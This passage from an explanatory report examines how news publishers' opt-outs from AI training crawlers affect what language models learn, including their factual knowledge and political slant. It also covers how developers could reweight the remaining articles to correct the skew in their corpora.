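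The researchers trained a base model on a corpus of 40 billion words that left out books and newspapers under publishers' control. They then continued training it on different kinds of withheld text. Training on newspapers (9 billion words) raised the model's total score across nine skills by 6.37%.

Most of the improvement was in language. The score for Norwegian grammar and usage rose from 38.3 to 58.2, and the translation score rose from 41.6 to 52.9. Without those two skills, the total would have fallen slightly. World knowledge barely changed, from 41.1 to 41.6, while reading comprehension and summarisation got worse. The 6.37% figure is therefore evidence that models learn Norwegian from newspapers, but it is little help in judging whether they also learn the news.

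The comparison has two other weaknesses. The newspaper model received 10,000 more training steps than the base model, so some of its gain may come from longer training. Extra training alone was not enough, though, because the same number of steps on fiction lowered the total by 1.4%. The base corpus also already contained about 3 billion words from newspapers that the project could use on more permissive terms, so both models were trained on some newspaper text.

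Copyrighted text made much less difference when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. The total score was 483.0 with all the copyrighted books and newspapers and 480.3 without them, a difference of 0.6%. For models trained from scratch, the difference was 6.7%.

De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. Mistral 7B may already have read so much text that adding more had little effect, or its original training data may have included similar books and newspapers. They could not tell which was right because Mistral has not disclosed that data. The first explanation would mean that a developer with enough other text can do without newspapers that opt out, while the second would mean that the model only seemed not to need newspapers because it had already learned from them.

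Newspapers can still add knowledge to an existing model. Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026), in *Reading the News*, continued training two newer Mistral models on 14.6 million articles from the Swedish publisher Bonnier News, whose titles include local papers. The table shows how the smaller model's scores changed after further training on news alone. This model has 3 billion parameters. Zero is the score for guessing and 100 is perfect.

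| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about Sweden | 15.8 | 31.3 |
| General-knowledge quiz in Swedish | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Swedish translation of MMLU, a common academic test | 49.0 | 21.2 |

Taken alone, the fall in the MMLU score would suggest that the news had made the model less knowledgeable. Borggren and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the model forgetting what it had learned before, and suggest that translated tests may also misjudge a model's Swedish. They did not train a comparison model on the same amount of other Swedish text, so part of the gain on the first two tests may come from training on more Swedish rather than on news. They also removed the quiz's current-affairs category because its answers go out of date.

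The amount of text available in each language probably explains much of the difference between the Norwegian and English results. The restricted Norwegian newspapers were more than a fifth the size of the base corpus, which also included several other languages. In the English experiment, the 1,158 news sites supplied about 4% of the tokens, and many other English sites repeat what newspapers report. FineWeb-Edu's educational filter had probably also removed a lot of news before the opt-outs were applied, so even the model trained without opt-outs saw less of it.

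### Would larger models or better tests find a gap?

Fan and colleagues warn that their models may have been too small to show the full effect, since larger models memorise more of their training data. But the gaps on Pinocchio narrowed in their longer training runs. No one appears to have published a larger matched comparison since.

Several larger models show that a developer can do without much of the withheld text, but none has an otherwise identical version trained on the full corpus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus at 8 and 70 billion parameters after applying opt-outs retroactively. On Borggren and colleagues' Swedish quiz, the smaller Apertus scored 61.1 and a Mistral model of similar size scored 60.1. On facts about Sweden, Apertus scored 18.4 and Mistral scored 20.6. The two models differ in too many other ways for these scores to isolate the effect of opt-outs.

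*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) went further and used only public-domain and openly licensed text. Its 7-billion-parameter models performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models trained with similar amounts of computation. However, those Llama models date from 2023, and this study also did not compare its models with otherwise identical ones trained without the licensing restriction.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) tested news more specifically by removing news articles and creative writing from a web corpus and training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of the rest. It later added separate modules for news and six other kinds of text. Another language model judged the news writing and gave the original model 76.0 and the full system 80.7. Taking out the news module lowered the score for news writing but had little effect on other tasks. These tests measured whether the model could write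 a convincing news article, which it could do without knowing what had happened in the world.

General benchmarks are poor at detecting missing news because their questions are mostly about science, common sense and long-established facts, while opt-outs applied at crawl time mainly affect new articles. A more sensitive test would use questions about events that happened after outlets opted out, grouped by how many outlets covered each event. If the gaps found so far are small because copies of the news remain available on other sites, the gap should be close to zero for events that hundreds of sites reported and largest for events that only one newspaper reported.

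### Can a model keep the facts but change its slant?

Withheld news can change a model's slant even if the model loses no facts. In the earlier example of ten regional newspapers, the five that opted out led with the tax cut's cost more often than the five that remained, so the opt-outs made that emphasis less common in the training data.

If all ten papers reported the size of the tax cut correctly, a model trained on the remaining five can still learn it, so the data compliance gap on that question is zero. The missingness is still non-ignorable for how the papers present the tax cut, because the remaining five can't be treated as representative of all ten.

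If left-leaning and right-leaning papers opt out at the same rate, the corpus may keep its political balance but still lose the only reports of a local court case.

Withholding articles could bias what a model learns even if its scores on general benchmarks don't change. Those benchmarks test whether the remaining text is enough to answer certain questions, not whether the withheld articles differ from the remaining ones from similar outlets. For a simple fact, the remaining text may be enough however different the withheld articles were.

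An average score can also hide a real loss. Suppose 1% of a benchmark's questions depend on withheld news, and accuracy on them falls from 60% to 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The overall score would drop by only 0.35 points, about as much as Fan and colleagues' three models differed by chance.

A positive gap also wouldn't prove that missingness is non-ignorable. If a computer fault deleted a random half of all medical articles, a model might learn less about medicine simply because it was trained on fewer of them, even though the articles were missing completely at random.

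## Do opt-outs change how models behave on political questions?

No published study appears to have measured whether opt-outs change how models answer political questions. Fan and colleagues trained models with and without the opted-out text, but they tested the models' knowledge, not whether their answers favoured one political side. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* covers websites and corpora, but not the models trained on them. Comparing chatbots from before and after 2023 wouldn't isolate the effect of opt-outs, because developers changed their models in many other ways over the same period.

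Opt-outs can affect a chatbot's slant only if they change the political mix of the training corpus, the pretrained model reflects that change, and the effect persists through post-training. The existing evidence addresses these steps separately.

### Which way do training corpora lean?

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that the training data of three families of open models leans left, even though right-leaning news outlets admit training crawlers more often than left-leaning ones. They took random samples from six datasets used to train these models, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models then labelled each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

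| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left for every one on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 example answers | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
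| OLMo 3 preferred and rejected answers | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones in a test on news articles that people had rated.

Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from 94 of the most visited American news sites. In the three corpora that record web addresses, 80% to 86% of these documents came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning by the study's measure, so most of this imbalance comes from the number of left-leaning outlets rather than how much text each one supplied.

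Opt-outs can shift a corpus to the right even if it still leans left. RefinedWeb predates most opt-outs, so it can serve as a baseline. Among news outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones block GPTBot. If RefinedWeb lost the same shares of its left-leaning and right-leaning documents, the ratio of left to right would fall from 2.27 to 1.90.

That estimate could be wrong in either direction. The 94 outlets supplied about 1.6% of RefinedWeb's documents, and 4.5% of its documents were political, so they supplied at most about a third of the political documents. Much of the rest probably comes from blogs, campaign groups and other sites that opt out less often. On the other hand, the study counts an outlet as left-leaning if more of its articles lean left than right. That group probably includes outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as neutral, and 58% of neutral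 outlets block GPTBot. If RefinedWeb lost 58% of the documents from the listed left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of those from the right-leaning ones, the ratio would still be at least 1.7.

The two newest pretraining corpora in the table, Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3, have the lowest ratios. Ceron and colleagues' counts give a ratio of 2.75 for the corpus behind OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, compared with 1.77 for Dolma 3. Opt-outs would lower the ratio, but they can't explain most of the drop. The right-leaning share of documents rose by about 40%, from 1.5% to 2.2%. Removing other documents could produce that increase only if the corpus shrank by nearly 30%, whereas opt-outs removed about 8% of the English tokens from Apertus. Differences in sources and filters are more likely causes.

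The ratio also leaves out neutral text, which opt-outs affect most. If a corpus lost only neutral reporting, the balance between left and right would stay the same, but partisan documents would make up more of its political text. A model trained on it might then take sides more often without moving left or right on average.

### What does a correlation over eight issues show?

Ceron and colleagues next asked whether models take the positions that are common in their training data. They chose eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and environmental protection. For each issue they counted the documents that supported a stated position (S) and those that opposed it (O), and calculated

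stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

In RefinedWeb, 658 documents supported expanding the welfare state and 310 opposed it, which gives a stance score of 0.36. A score of 1 would mean every document that took a position was in favour.

The researchers tested the models on 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. They gave each model 72 versions of every statement and sampled 30 answers per version. They then averaged the answers to score each model's stance on every issue from −1 to 1.

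The stances of models and datasets correlated at 0.88 on average across seven pairs. Six of the correlations were between 0.88 and 0.96. The seventh, for Pythia and The Pile, was 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

Each correlation is based on only eight points, so even some of the high ones are imprecise. Falcon 2's interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The choice of issues is a larger problem. Support counts as left-leaning on four of them and right-leaning on the other four. A left-leaning corpus and a left-leaning model will therefore both tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest, and they will correlate strongly whether or not the model was trained on that corpus. The four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, even though the researchers chose model families with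 as little overlap in training data as possible. A model would therefore probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own.

The correlation is also a poor way to detect the kind of change that opt-outs would cause. If RefinedWeb lost 19.6% of the documents on the left of each issue and 4.1% of those on the right, all eight stances would move to the right by between 0.06 and 0.09. On welfare, for example, the stance would fall from 0.36 to 0.28. Yet the new stances would correlate with the old ones at 0.99, so a model that matched one version of the corpus would match the other almost equally well. To detect the effect of opt-outs, researchers would have to compare how far models lean as well as the pattern across issues.

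Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, made a more detailed comparison. They searched five corpora for documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. For a case about lethal injection, they found 206 documents in Dolma, an earlier version of OLMo's corpus. A language model rated how strongly each document supported the court's decision. The answers of the eight models they tested correlated with the views in the corpora, but not strongly with those of Americans surveyed on the same cases.

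Matching a corpus on 32 specific disputes is harder than sharing its general lean, so this is better evidence that models absorb the views in their training text. But only the two OLMo models were certainly trained on the corpus Xu and colleagues compared them with. For the other models, the researchers used the closest public substitute or had no corpus to compare. Neither study changed a corpus to test whether the model would change too.

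### What happens when researchers change the text?

Most experiments of this kind add text to a model's training. In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues continued pretraining existing models on politically slanted text. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarizes their work as showing that political bias in a corpus carries through to a model's predictions on later tasks.

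Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, separated the effect of slant from that of subject matter. They started with Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen relatively little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date
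- a random sample of Chinese web text that excluded the other two sets

The researchers then put each version through standard post-training in English and asked it in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable to the government, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. When they asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on extra web text answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news called it a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news rejected the label.

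The difference between the two kinds of news is the most relevant result for opt-outs. Both sets covered similar topics at the same time, so the model must have responded to how the articles presented them. In the example of ten regional newspapers, the five that opted out covered the same tax cut as the others but emphasised its cost more often. If a model can learn such an emphasis when researchers add articles, it could also lose some of it when publishers withhold them. The added slant remained after post-training, although that training was in English and the questions were in Chinese.

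The size of this effect can't be used to estimate what would happen if an American newspaper opted out. The 6,400 articles came at the end of pretraining, were in a language the model had read little of, and all had the same slant. An American newspaper's articles are spread through trillions of tokens of English, and removing them would leave many other outlets' coverage of the same events.

Opt-outs also remove less text when other sites have copied it. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long passages with scripted or state-curated news. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total, but only 12% of these came from known government or news sites. An opt-out by the original publishers would therefore have left most of this text in the corpus. The share left would probably be smaller for ordinary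 news, because newspapers often try to prevent copying, while governments want others to repeat their messages.

In the same study, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers, so that text in the language mostly reflects one country's media. When asked in those languages, commercial chatbots described governments more favourably if the country had more state control of the media.

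This pattern partly reflects missing text, because governments that control the media suppress criticism as well as publishing praise. But the comparison can't separate the effect of suppressed criticism from that of published praise, and countries with little media freedom differ from others in many ways that could affect what people write. The pattern does suggest that opt-outs might matter most in languages with only a few independent newspapers, where opt-outs by those papers could leave state media supplying most of the news. Waight and colleagues note that publishers of high-quality text are making it harder to access while governments give theirs away.

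Experiments that remove political text are rare. Communications of the ACM describes one by Fulay and colleagues, who removed the small amount of explicitly political content from several fine-tuning datasets before training models on them. The models still scored liberal statements higher. But fine-tuning is a later stage of training, and pretraining had already exposed the models to a great deal of political text. The experiment shows that a lean can persist when one stage of training contains no political text, but it can't show what would have happened if the pretraining corpus had been different.

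### Does the slant come from post-training instead?

If post-training completely determined a chatbot's political slant, changes in the corpus would not affect that slant. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, come close to the view that post-training does determine it for international politics. They compared seven pretrained models (base models) with the chat versions that the same companies made from them.

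The researchers described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft after the aircraft entered its airspace, and asked models which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' names and roles, and also asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of picking the first answer wouldn't look like a preference. They drew their main results from the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models answered the two opposite questions consistently.

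Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its base model was close to neutral between China and other countries, but its chat model favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region. All three Western models moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. With only seven pairs, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. A test that also used the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence (p = 0.032).

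Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of the stances were already present in the base models. The base version of OLMo 3 leaned in the same direction as its post-trained versions on every issue, and the model's correlation with the training data rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training.

The findings disagree partly because the questions covered different subjects. The web contains a great deal of argument about welfare and climate policy, which a model can absorb. Bladon and Bent used invented incidents that could involve any two countries, and they left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which existing text is partisan. A base model could easily be neutral about an invented airspace dispute and still have learned a political lean on taxes.

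Neutral answers from a base model can also be misleading, because these models often don't answer the question. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have preferences that their test doesn't bring out. In Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), base models looked neutral on political tests, but their answers were often incoherent. Rozado suggests that a lean from pretraining might therefore become visible only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning itself was neutral.

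In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) later tested six base models in four ways. They scored near the centre on political questionnaires but leaned mildly left in their policy proposals, their tone towards politicians, and their vocabulary, which was compared with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress. The 20 chat models leaned further left, and each had a more biased overall score than any base model.

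Other evidence suggests that both stages matter, and that their influence varies by subject. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) tested American and Chinese models with 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese. On issues concerning China, the language of the prompt influenced bias more than the model's country of origin did, as one would expect if models reproduce differences between Chinese and English text. On American governance and foreign policy, the country of origin predicted bias better. Post-training could explain this, but so could the different corpora that companies in the two countries choose.

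The most likely explanation for how models answer questions about domestic politics is that pretraining gives a model a mild lean and post-training usually strengthens it. The OLMo 3 data fit this explanation because the political documents used in post-training leaned further left than those in any pretraining corpus. But OLMo 3 is the only model family for which Ceron and colleagues had data from every training stage.

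Post-training also varies between developers. Rozado's ranking includes two chat models built on Mixtral 8x7B. The one from Mistral, which also made the base model, was the seventh least biased of the 20, while the one from Nous Research was eighteenth. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 70B built from the same base model. The study asked each model whether claims on social media were true, and varied the job of the person posting. Tülu 3, an open training recipe, made the model slightly more likely to doubt people with lower-status jobs, but Meta's own post-training did not. The same opt-outs could therefore affect two chatbots differently even if both companies used the same corpus.

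### Would anyone be able to measure the effect?

In early 2024, after Wired reported that right-wing outlets were leaving their sites open to AI crawlers, two researchers disagreed about whether this would affect models. David Rozado expected some effect, but Jeremy Baum, who had tested ChatGPT's political answers, doubted that it would be measurable.

Rozado's 2025 paper suggests that opt-outs could have an effect because a pretrained model may favour the viewpoints most common in its corpus. Rozado notes that news is probably a small part of most corpora, but thinks the share of political text that comes from news outlets matters more. Companies don't publish that share, though counts by Ceron and colleagues give a partial answer. The 94 large American outlets supplied at most about a third of the political documents in RefinedWeb and a fifth of those in Dolma 3, which is enough for their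 decisions about opting out to matter.

In 2023, Baum and John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *The politics of AI* that the people who rate a chatbot's answers during post-training were perhaps a much more important source of bias than the training data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the raters' bias was the bias that worried him most.

Later studies mostly support Baum about the importance of post-training, but that doesn't make the corpus irrelevant. In a simple model,

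chatbot's lean = a × (base model's lean) + b

where b is what post-training adds and a is how much of the original lean survives. If opt-outs shift the base model's lean by some amount, the chatbot's lean shifts by a times that amount, however large b is. Baum's argument is about b. Opt-outs would have no effect only if a were zero, and the Llama 2 experiment suggests that it isn't, since the slant that Waight and colleagues added was still there after post-training.

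The effect would probably be small, however. In RefinedWeb, 68% of the documents that take a position on expanding the welfare state support it. If left-leaning and right-leaning documents disappeared at the rates at which news outlets of the same leaning block GPTBot, that share would fall to 64%. If only a third of the documents came from news outlets and the rest were unaffected, it would fall to about 67%. In that case, a model that reproduced the mix exactly would shift by about one percentage point, though post-training could make the shift smaller or larger.

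Existing political tests can't reliably detect a difference between two chatbots caused by opt-outs. According to *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, small changes in a question's format can substantially shift a model's measured position. Rozado was probably right that opt-outs have an effect, and Baum was probably right that nobody could find it by testing commercial chatbots. AlDahoul and Zaki detected an effect of less than one percentage point by holding almost everything else constant and using about 30,000 prompts for each version of a model. The effect of opt-outs could be larger for an issue that few outlets cover, or in a language with few newspapers.

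### What experiment would settle it?

Researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on corpora that differ only in their news. Common Crawl's archive still contains much of what the outlets published before they opted out, so a team could assemble five versions of the same corpus:

| Corpus | News it would contain |
|---|---|
| Full | Articles from all outlets |
| Opt-out | Only articles from outlets that stayed open |
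| Random loss | All outlets, minus enough randomly chosen articles to match the size of the opt-out corpus |
| Open sample | A fixed amount of text for each combination of slant, factual rating and outlet size, all from outlets that stayed open |
| Withheld sample | The same amounts for the same combinations, all from outlets that opted out |

Comparing models trained on the full and opt-out corpora would show the total effect of opt-outs. The random-loss corpus controls for having less news overall. If models trained on it behaved like those trained on the opt-out corpus, it wouldn't matter which outlets had opted out.

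The last two corpora would test whether the missingness is non-ignorable. Their mix of outlets is the same on every trait the developer knows, so any consistent difference between their models would have to come from something those traits miss. In the newspaper example, models trained on the withheld sample would lead with the tax cut's cost more often. If the models gave similar answers, similar outlets could replace those that had opted out, at least on the questions tested.

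The team would also need a second version of each corpus that excludes copies of the withheld articles from other sites. If opt-outs changed the models only after the team removed these copies, then the copies currently prevent that change.

The researchers should test each model before and after post-training, and post-train all the models the same way. Repeating this with a second post-training recipe would show whether the result depends on one developer's methods. For the base models, they could avoid invalid answers by comparing the probabilities of two matched continuations, such as one sentence about the tax cut's cost and another about growth. For the chat models, they could ask short, neutral questions and record what each answer mentions first. The questions should include issues that many outlets covered, issues that only a few covered, and subjects unrelated to the news. Differences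 between models on the unrelated subjects would show how much they vary for reasons other than opt-outs.

Chance differences between training runs would be the main obstacle. Generating 10,000 answers from each model would take little compute, but with only one model per corpus, the team couldn't tell whether a difference came from the corpus or from the random order of the training data, however many answers it generated. It would have to train several models on each corpus. If the share of answers leading with the cost typically varied by one percentage point between runs on the same corpus, detecting a two-point effect with 80% probability would take about six runs per corpus, and detecting a one-point effect would take about 17.

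Thirty runs, six for each of the five corpora, might be feasible with models as small as those Fan and colleagues trained, but such models may answer political questions too poorly to show much. A practical compromise would be to train small models on all five corpora, measure them mainly by the probabilities they assign to matched sentences, and then repeat only the comparison between the full and opt-out corpora with larger models.

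## When can reweighting correct the skew?

A developer who can't use the withheld articles can change how much weight each remaining article gets. In the tax-cut example, opt-outs reduced the neutral outlets' share of the articles from 60% to 39.6%. Giving the remaining neutral articles more weight can bring that share back to 60%. The more closely the remaining articles resemble the missing ones, the better this also restores the corpus's original coverage of the tax cut.

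### How do the weights work?

Survey statisticians have two standard ways to calculate weights. In post-stratification, they divide the target population into groups of known size and make each group count in proportion to that size. Each article's weight is the number of articles its group has in the target population divided by the number the group has in the corpus. This is 600/252, or 2.38, for the neutral outlets and 400/384, or 1.04, for the right-leaning outlets.

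Inverse-probability weighting weights each article by one divided by its chance of being in the corpus. A neutral article has a 42% chance, so its weight is 1/0.42, or 2.38, and it represents itself and 1.38 missing articles. The two methods give the same weight here because the 42% comes from the group sizes. When many traits are known, some combinations have too few articles to form a group, but a statistical model can estimate the chance for those articles.

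To see why these weights recover the target, consider all the articles with the same known traits, x. A share P(R = 1 | x) of them is in the corpus, and the missing ones add nothing to the total. If each article in the corpus has a weight of 1/P(R = 1 | x), the group's weighted average is

P(R = 1 | x) × E(Y | x, R = 1) / P(R = 1 | x) = E(Y | x, R = 1)

The probability cancels out only if it is above zero, so the method needs overlap. If the articles are missing at random, the collected articles with traits x have the same average as all articles with those traits, so the result equals E(Y | x). Averaging over the groups in their true proportions then gives E(Y), the average for the whole target population.

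In the earlier example, the withheld articles in each group led with the tax cut's cost as often as the available ones, so the weights raise the overall share of articles leading with the cost from 45.9% back to 54%.

Y can be any number calculated from an article, including the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the article's text. Training on the weighted articles therefore minimizes, on average, the same loss as training on the full corpus. Machine-learning researchers call this method importance weighting. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the general weight as an item's probability in the target data divided by its probability in the available data.

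Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because it depends more on fewer articles. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish expresses the loss as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,846, so the effective sample size is 542, or 85% of the 636 articles in the corpus. The formula treats articles as independent, but articles from one outlet tend to resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower. The loss also grows quickly as outlets withhold more articles. If the neutral outlets withheld 95% of theirs, each of their remaining articles would need a weight of 20, and the corpus of 414 articles would have an effective sample size of only about 81.

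### Which groups and survival rates should the weights use?

The weight of 2.38 is based on the share of neutral outlets that block GPTBot, but the correct weight depends on the share of neutral outlets' articles that is missing. If the outlets that opted out were the larger ones and published 75% of those articles, the correct weight would be 4. A weight of 2.38 would raise the neutral share only to 47%.

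Copies of withheld articles on other sites cause the opposite error. If half of the withheld articles in each group reached the corpus this way, the neutral outlets would already supply 52% of it. Weights based on robots.txt would then push their share to 71%, well above the target.

Most of the skew lies within broad site categories, so weighting by category would not correct it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* reports that just over 14% of popular news and politics sites block GPTBot, compared with 4% of shopping sites. A developer who weighted by these categories would count each news article about 1.2 times, which is far too little for neutral outlets and slightly too much for right-leaning ones.

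A developer correcting for several ratings at once should calculate the blocking rate for each combination of ratings rather than multiply the separate weights. Outlets with a high factual rating would need a weight of 2.24 based on that rating alone, since 55.4% of them block GPTBot. Multiplying this by the neutral outlets' 2.38 would give an outlet with both ratings a weight of 5.3. That weight would be correct only if 81% of such outlets blocked GPTBot, which is unlikely because the two groups probably consist largely of the same outlets. If the developer knows only the target total for each rating, it can use raking, a survey method that adjusts the weights to match each set of totals in turn and repeats until they match them all.

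### What if the missing articles say something different?

Suppose auditors find that the tax cut cost twice as much as the government had forecast. Among the neutral outlets, 90% of the withheld articles report this finding, but only 50% of the available ones do. The true share for the group is

0.58 × 90% + 0.42 × 50% = 73.2%

The corpus has 252 neutral articles, of which 126, or 50%, report the finding. Weighting the whole group by 2.38 raises these counts to about 600 and 300, so the share is still 50%. Any other weight on the whole group also gives 50%, because it multiplies both counts equally.

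The effect on the whole corpus depends on how often the right-leaning outlets report the finding in the articles they withhold. The table assumes that they report it as often there as in their available articles.

| Right-leaning articles that report the finding | True share of all articles | Share in the corpus without weights | Share with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59.9% | 44.0% | 46.0% |
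| 60% | 67.9% | 56.0% | 54.0% |

Reweighting removes about an eighth of the error in the first case but increases it in the second, because it gives more influence to a group whose surviving articles report the finding less often. The mix of outlets is exactly 60:40 in both cases, so a correct mix is no evidence that the corpus reports events as the full set of articles would.

Weights that depended on content could fix this. Neutral articles that report the finding would need a weight of 3.49, and the others 1.28. But the developer would have to know how many of the withheld articles report the finding to calculate these weights.

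### What if no outlet is left to reweight?

Suppose a hospital closes in 2026, and the only three newspapers that cover the closure have blocked all training crawlers since 2023. If no other site copies their reports, an article about the closure has zero probability of being in the corpus. Reweighting can't correct this gap, because the weight is the inverse of that probability, which would be 1/0, and there is no article to apply it to.

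The corpus may still contain thousands of articles that these papers published before 2023. Giving those articles more weight would help a model learn what the papers covered then, such as the hospital's earlier budgets, but none of them mention the closure because they predate it. Retroactive removal, which the Apertus team used, would delete even these older articles.

This failure is easy to miss if the groups are broad. The developer might group the three papers under "regional newspapers", 40% of which still admit crawlers. Every group would then have some articles in the corpus, and the calculation would give this one an ordinary weight of 2.5. But the remaining papers didn't cover the closure, so the articles missing from this group are not missing at random. The same failure occurs if the developer ignores publication dates and uses a newspaper's coverage of the 2019 election to represent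 its coverage of the 2024 one.

Reweighting also works poorly when only one outlet in a group remains. If one small paper represents itself and 50 that opted out, its mistakes and preferences count 51 times. Survey statisticians often cap such extreme weights, which makes estimates more stable but leaves the group underrepresented.

### How often can training repeat the same text?

Developers mostly apply weights by changing how often they train on each source. In the example, they could train on the neutral articles an average of 2.38 times and the right-leaning ones an average of 1.04 times. They could also use every neutral article once and only 168 of the 384 right-leaning ones, which gives the same 60:40 mix without repetition but discards 216 articles.

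A third option is to use each article once and multiply its loss by its weight. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is equivalent to repeating text if the model learns from the whole dataset at every step. Real training uses small random batches, and there a model learns faster from repeated text but is more likely to overfit, learning quirks of that text that don't carry over to new text.

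*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) has been the standard reference on repetition. It found, across more than 400 trained models, that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text each time. Its model with 8.7 billion parameters ended with a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. Gains continued until about 16 passes and then faded quickly. By the paper's formula, 2.38 passes over a set of articles are equivalent to one pass over about 2.32 times as much text.

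In the 2023 formula, the benefit of repetition levels off, but Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that too many passes over the data make a model worse. The damage comes sooner with larger models and smaller datasets. Strong weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's internal numbers small, reduced this damage by about 70%.

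Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. Loss was higher when the same number of repeats fell on fewer documents, or when training went over one part of the data several times before moving on. Developers would therefore do better to spread the extra weight across many news articles and throughout training.

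These studies mostly repeated an entire dataset, whereas a developer correcting for opt-outs would repeat only some of the news. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to this, repeating one specialised source and filling the rest of the training budget with new web text. The best number of passes was five or six for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text.

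They also held a source's share of training constant and replaced new text with repeats. Four passes over mathematics text did little harm, but results on Wikipedia got much worse after more than two. The study didn't repeat news, which probably behaves more like Wikipedia than like mathematics because each article contains specific facts that other articles can't supply. If so, the example's weight of 2.38 is low enough for repetition to help, but slightly too high for repeated articles to be a good substitute for new ones.

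### Do weights change what a large model learns?

Importance weights can lose their effect in large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly influenced the networks early in training, but after enough passes over the training data, differently weighted networks classified the test images in much the same way. The same happened with a language model trained to recognise paraphrases, although it took more than 100 passes, compared with the usual three or four.

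Weights matter when a model has to trade one error against another, which a network that can classify every training image correctly doesn't have to do. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, showed that a broad family of reweighting methods leads large networks to nearly the same result as no weighting.

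Pretraining a language model is different in an important way, because the same words can have several correct continuations. Suppose a short prompt about the tax cut continues with its cost in some articles and with economic growth in others. Let A and B be the total weights of the two sets of articles, and let q be the probability that the model gives to the cost. The weighted loss is

−A log(q) − B log(1 − q)

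This is lowest when q = A / (A + B). The model's best answer therefore depends on the weights, however large the model is, unless the earlier text is distinctive enough to identify a single article, which the model can then memorise. Many passes over a small set of articles make memorisation more likely, so very heavy weights could make reweighting less effective.

How the developer applies the weights may also matter. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images of one class, the networks predicted the other class more often, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't reverse this. This suggests that changing how often training uses each article is safer than multiplying its loss. But these classifiers were trained for up to 1,000 passes, so the result may not apply to a language model trained on most of its corpus only once.

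### How do developers choose weights now?

Developers already reweight their corpora, a practice called data mixing, but usually to improve performance. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as finding the mixture of sources that gives a trained model the lowest loss on a validation set, which is text kept out of training.

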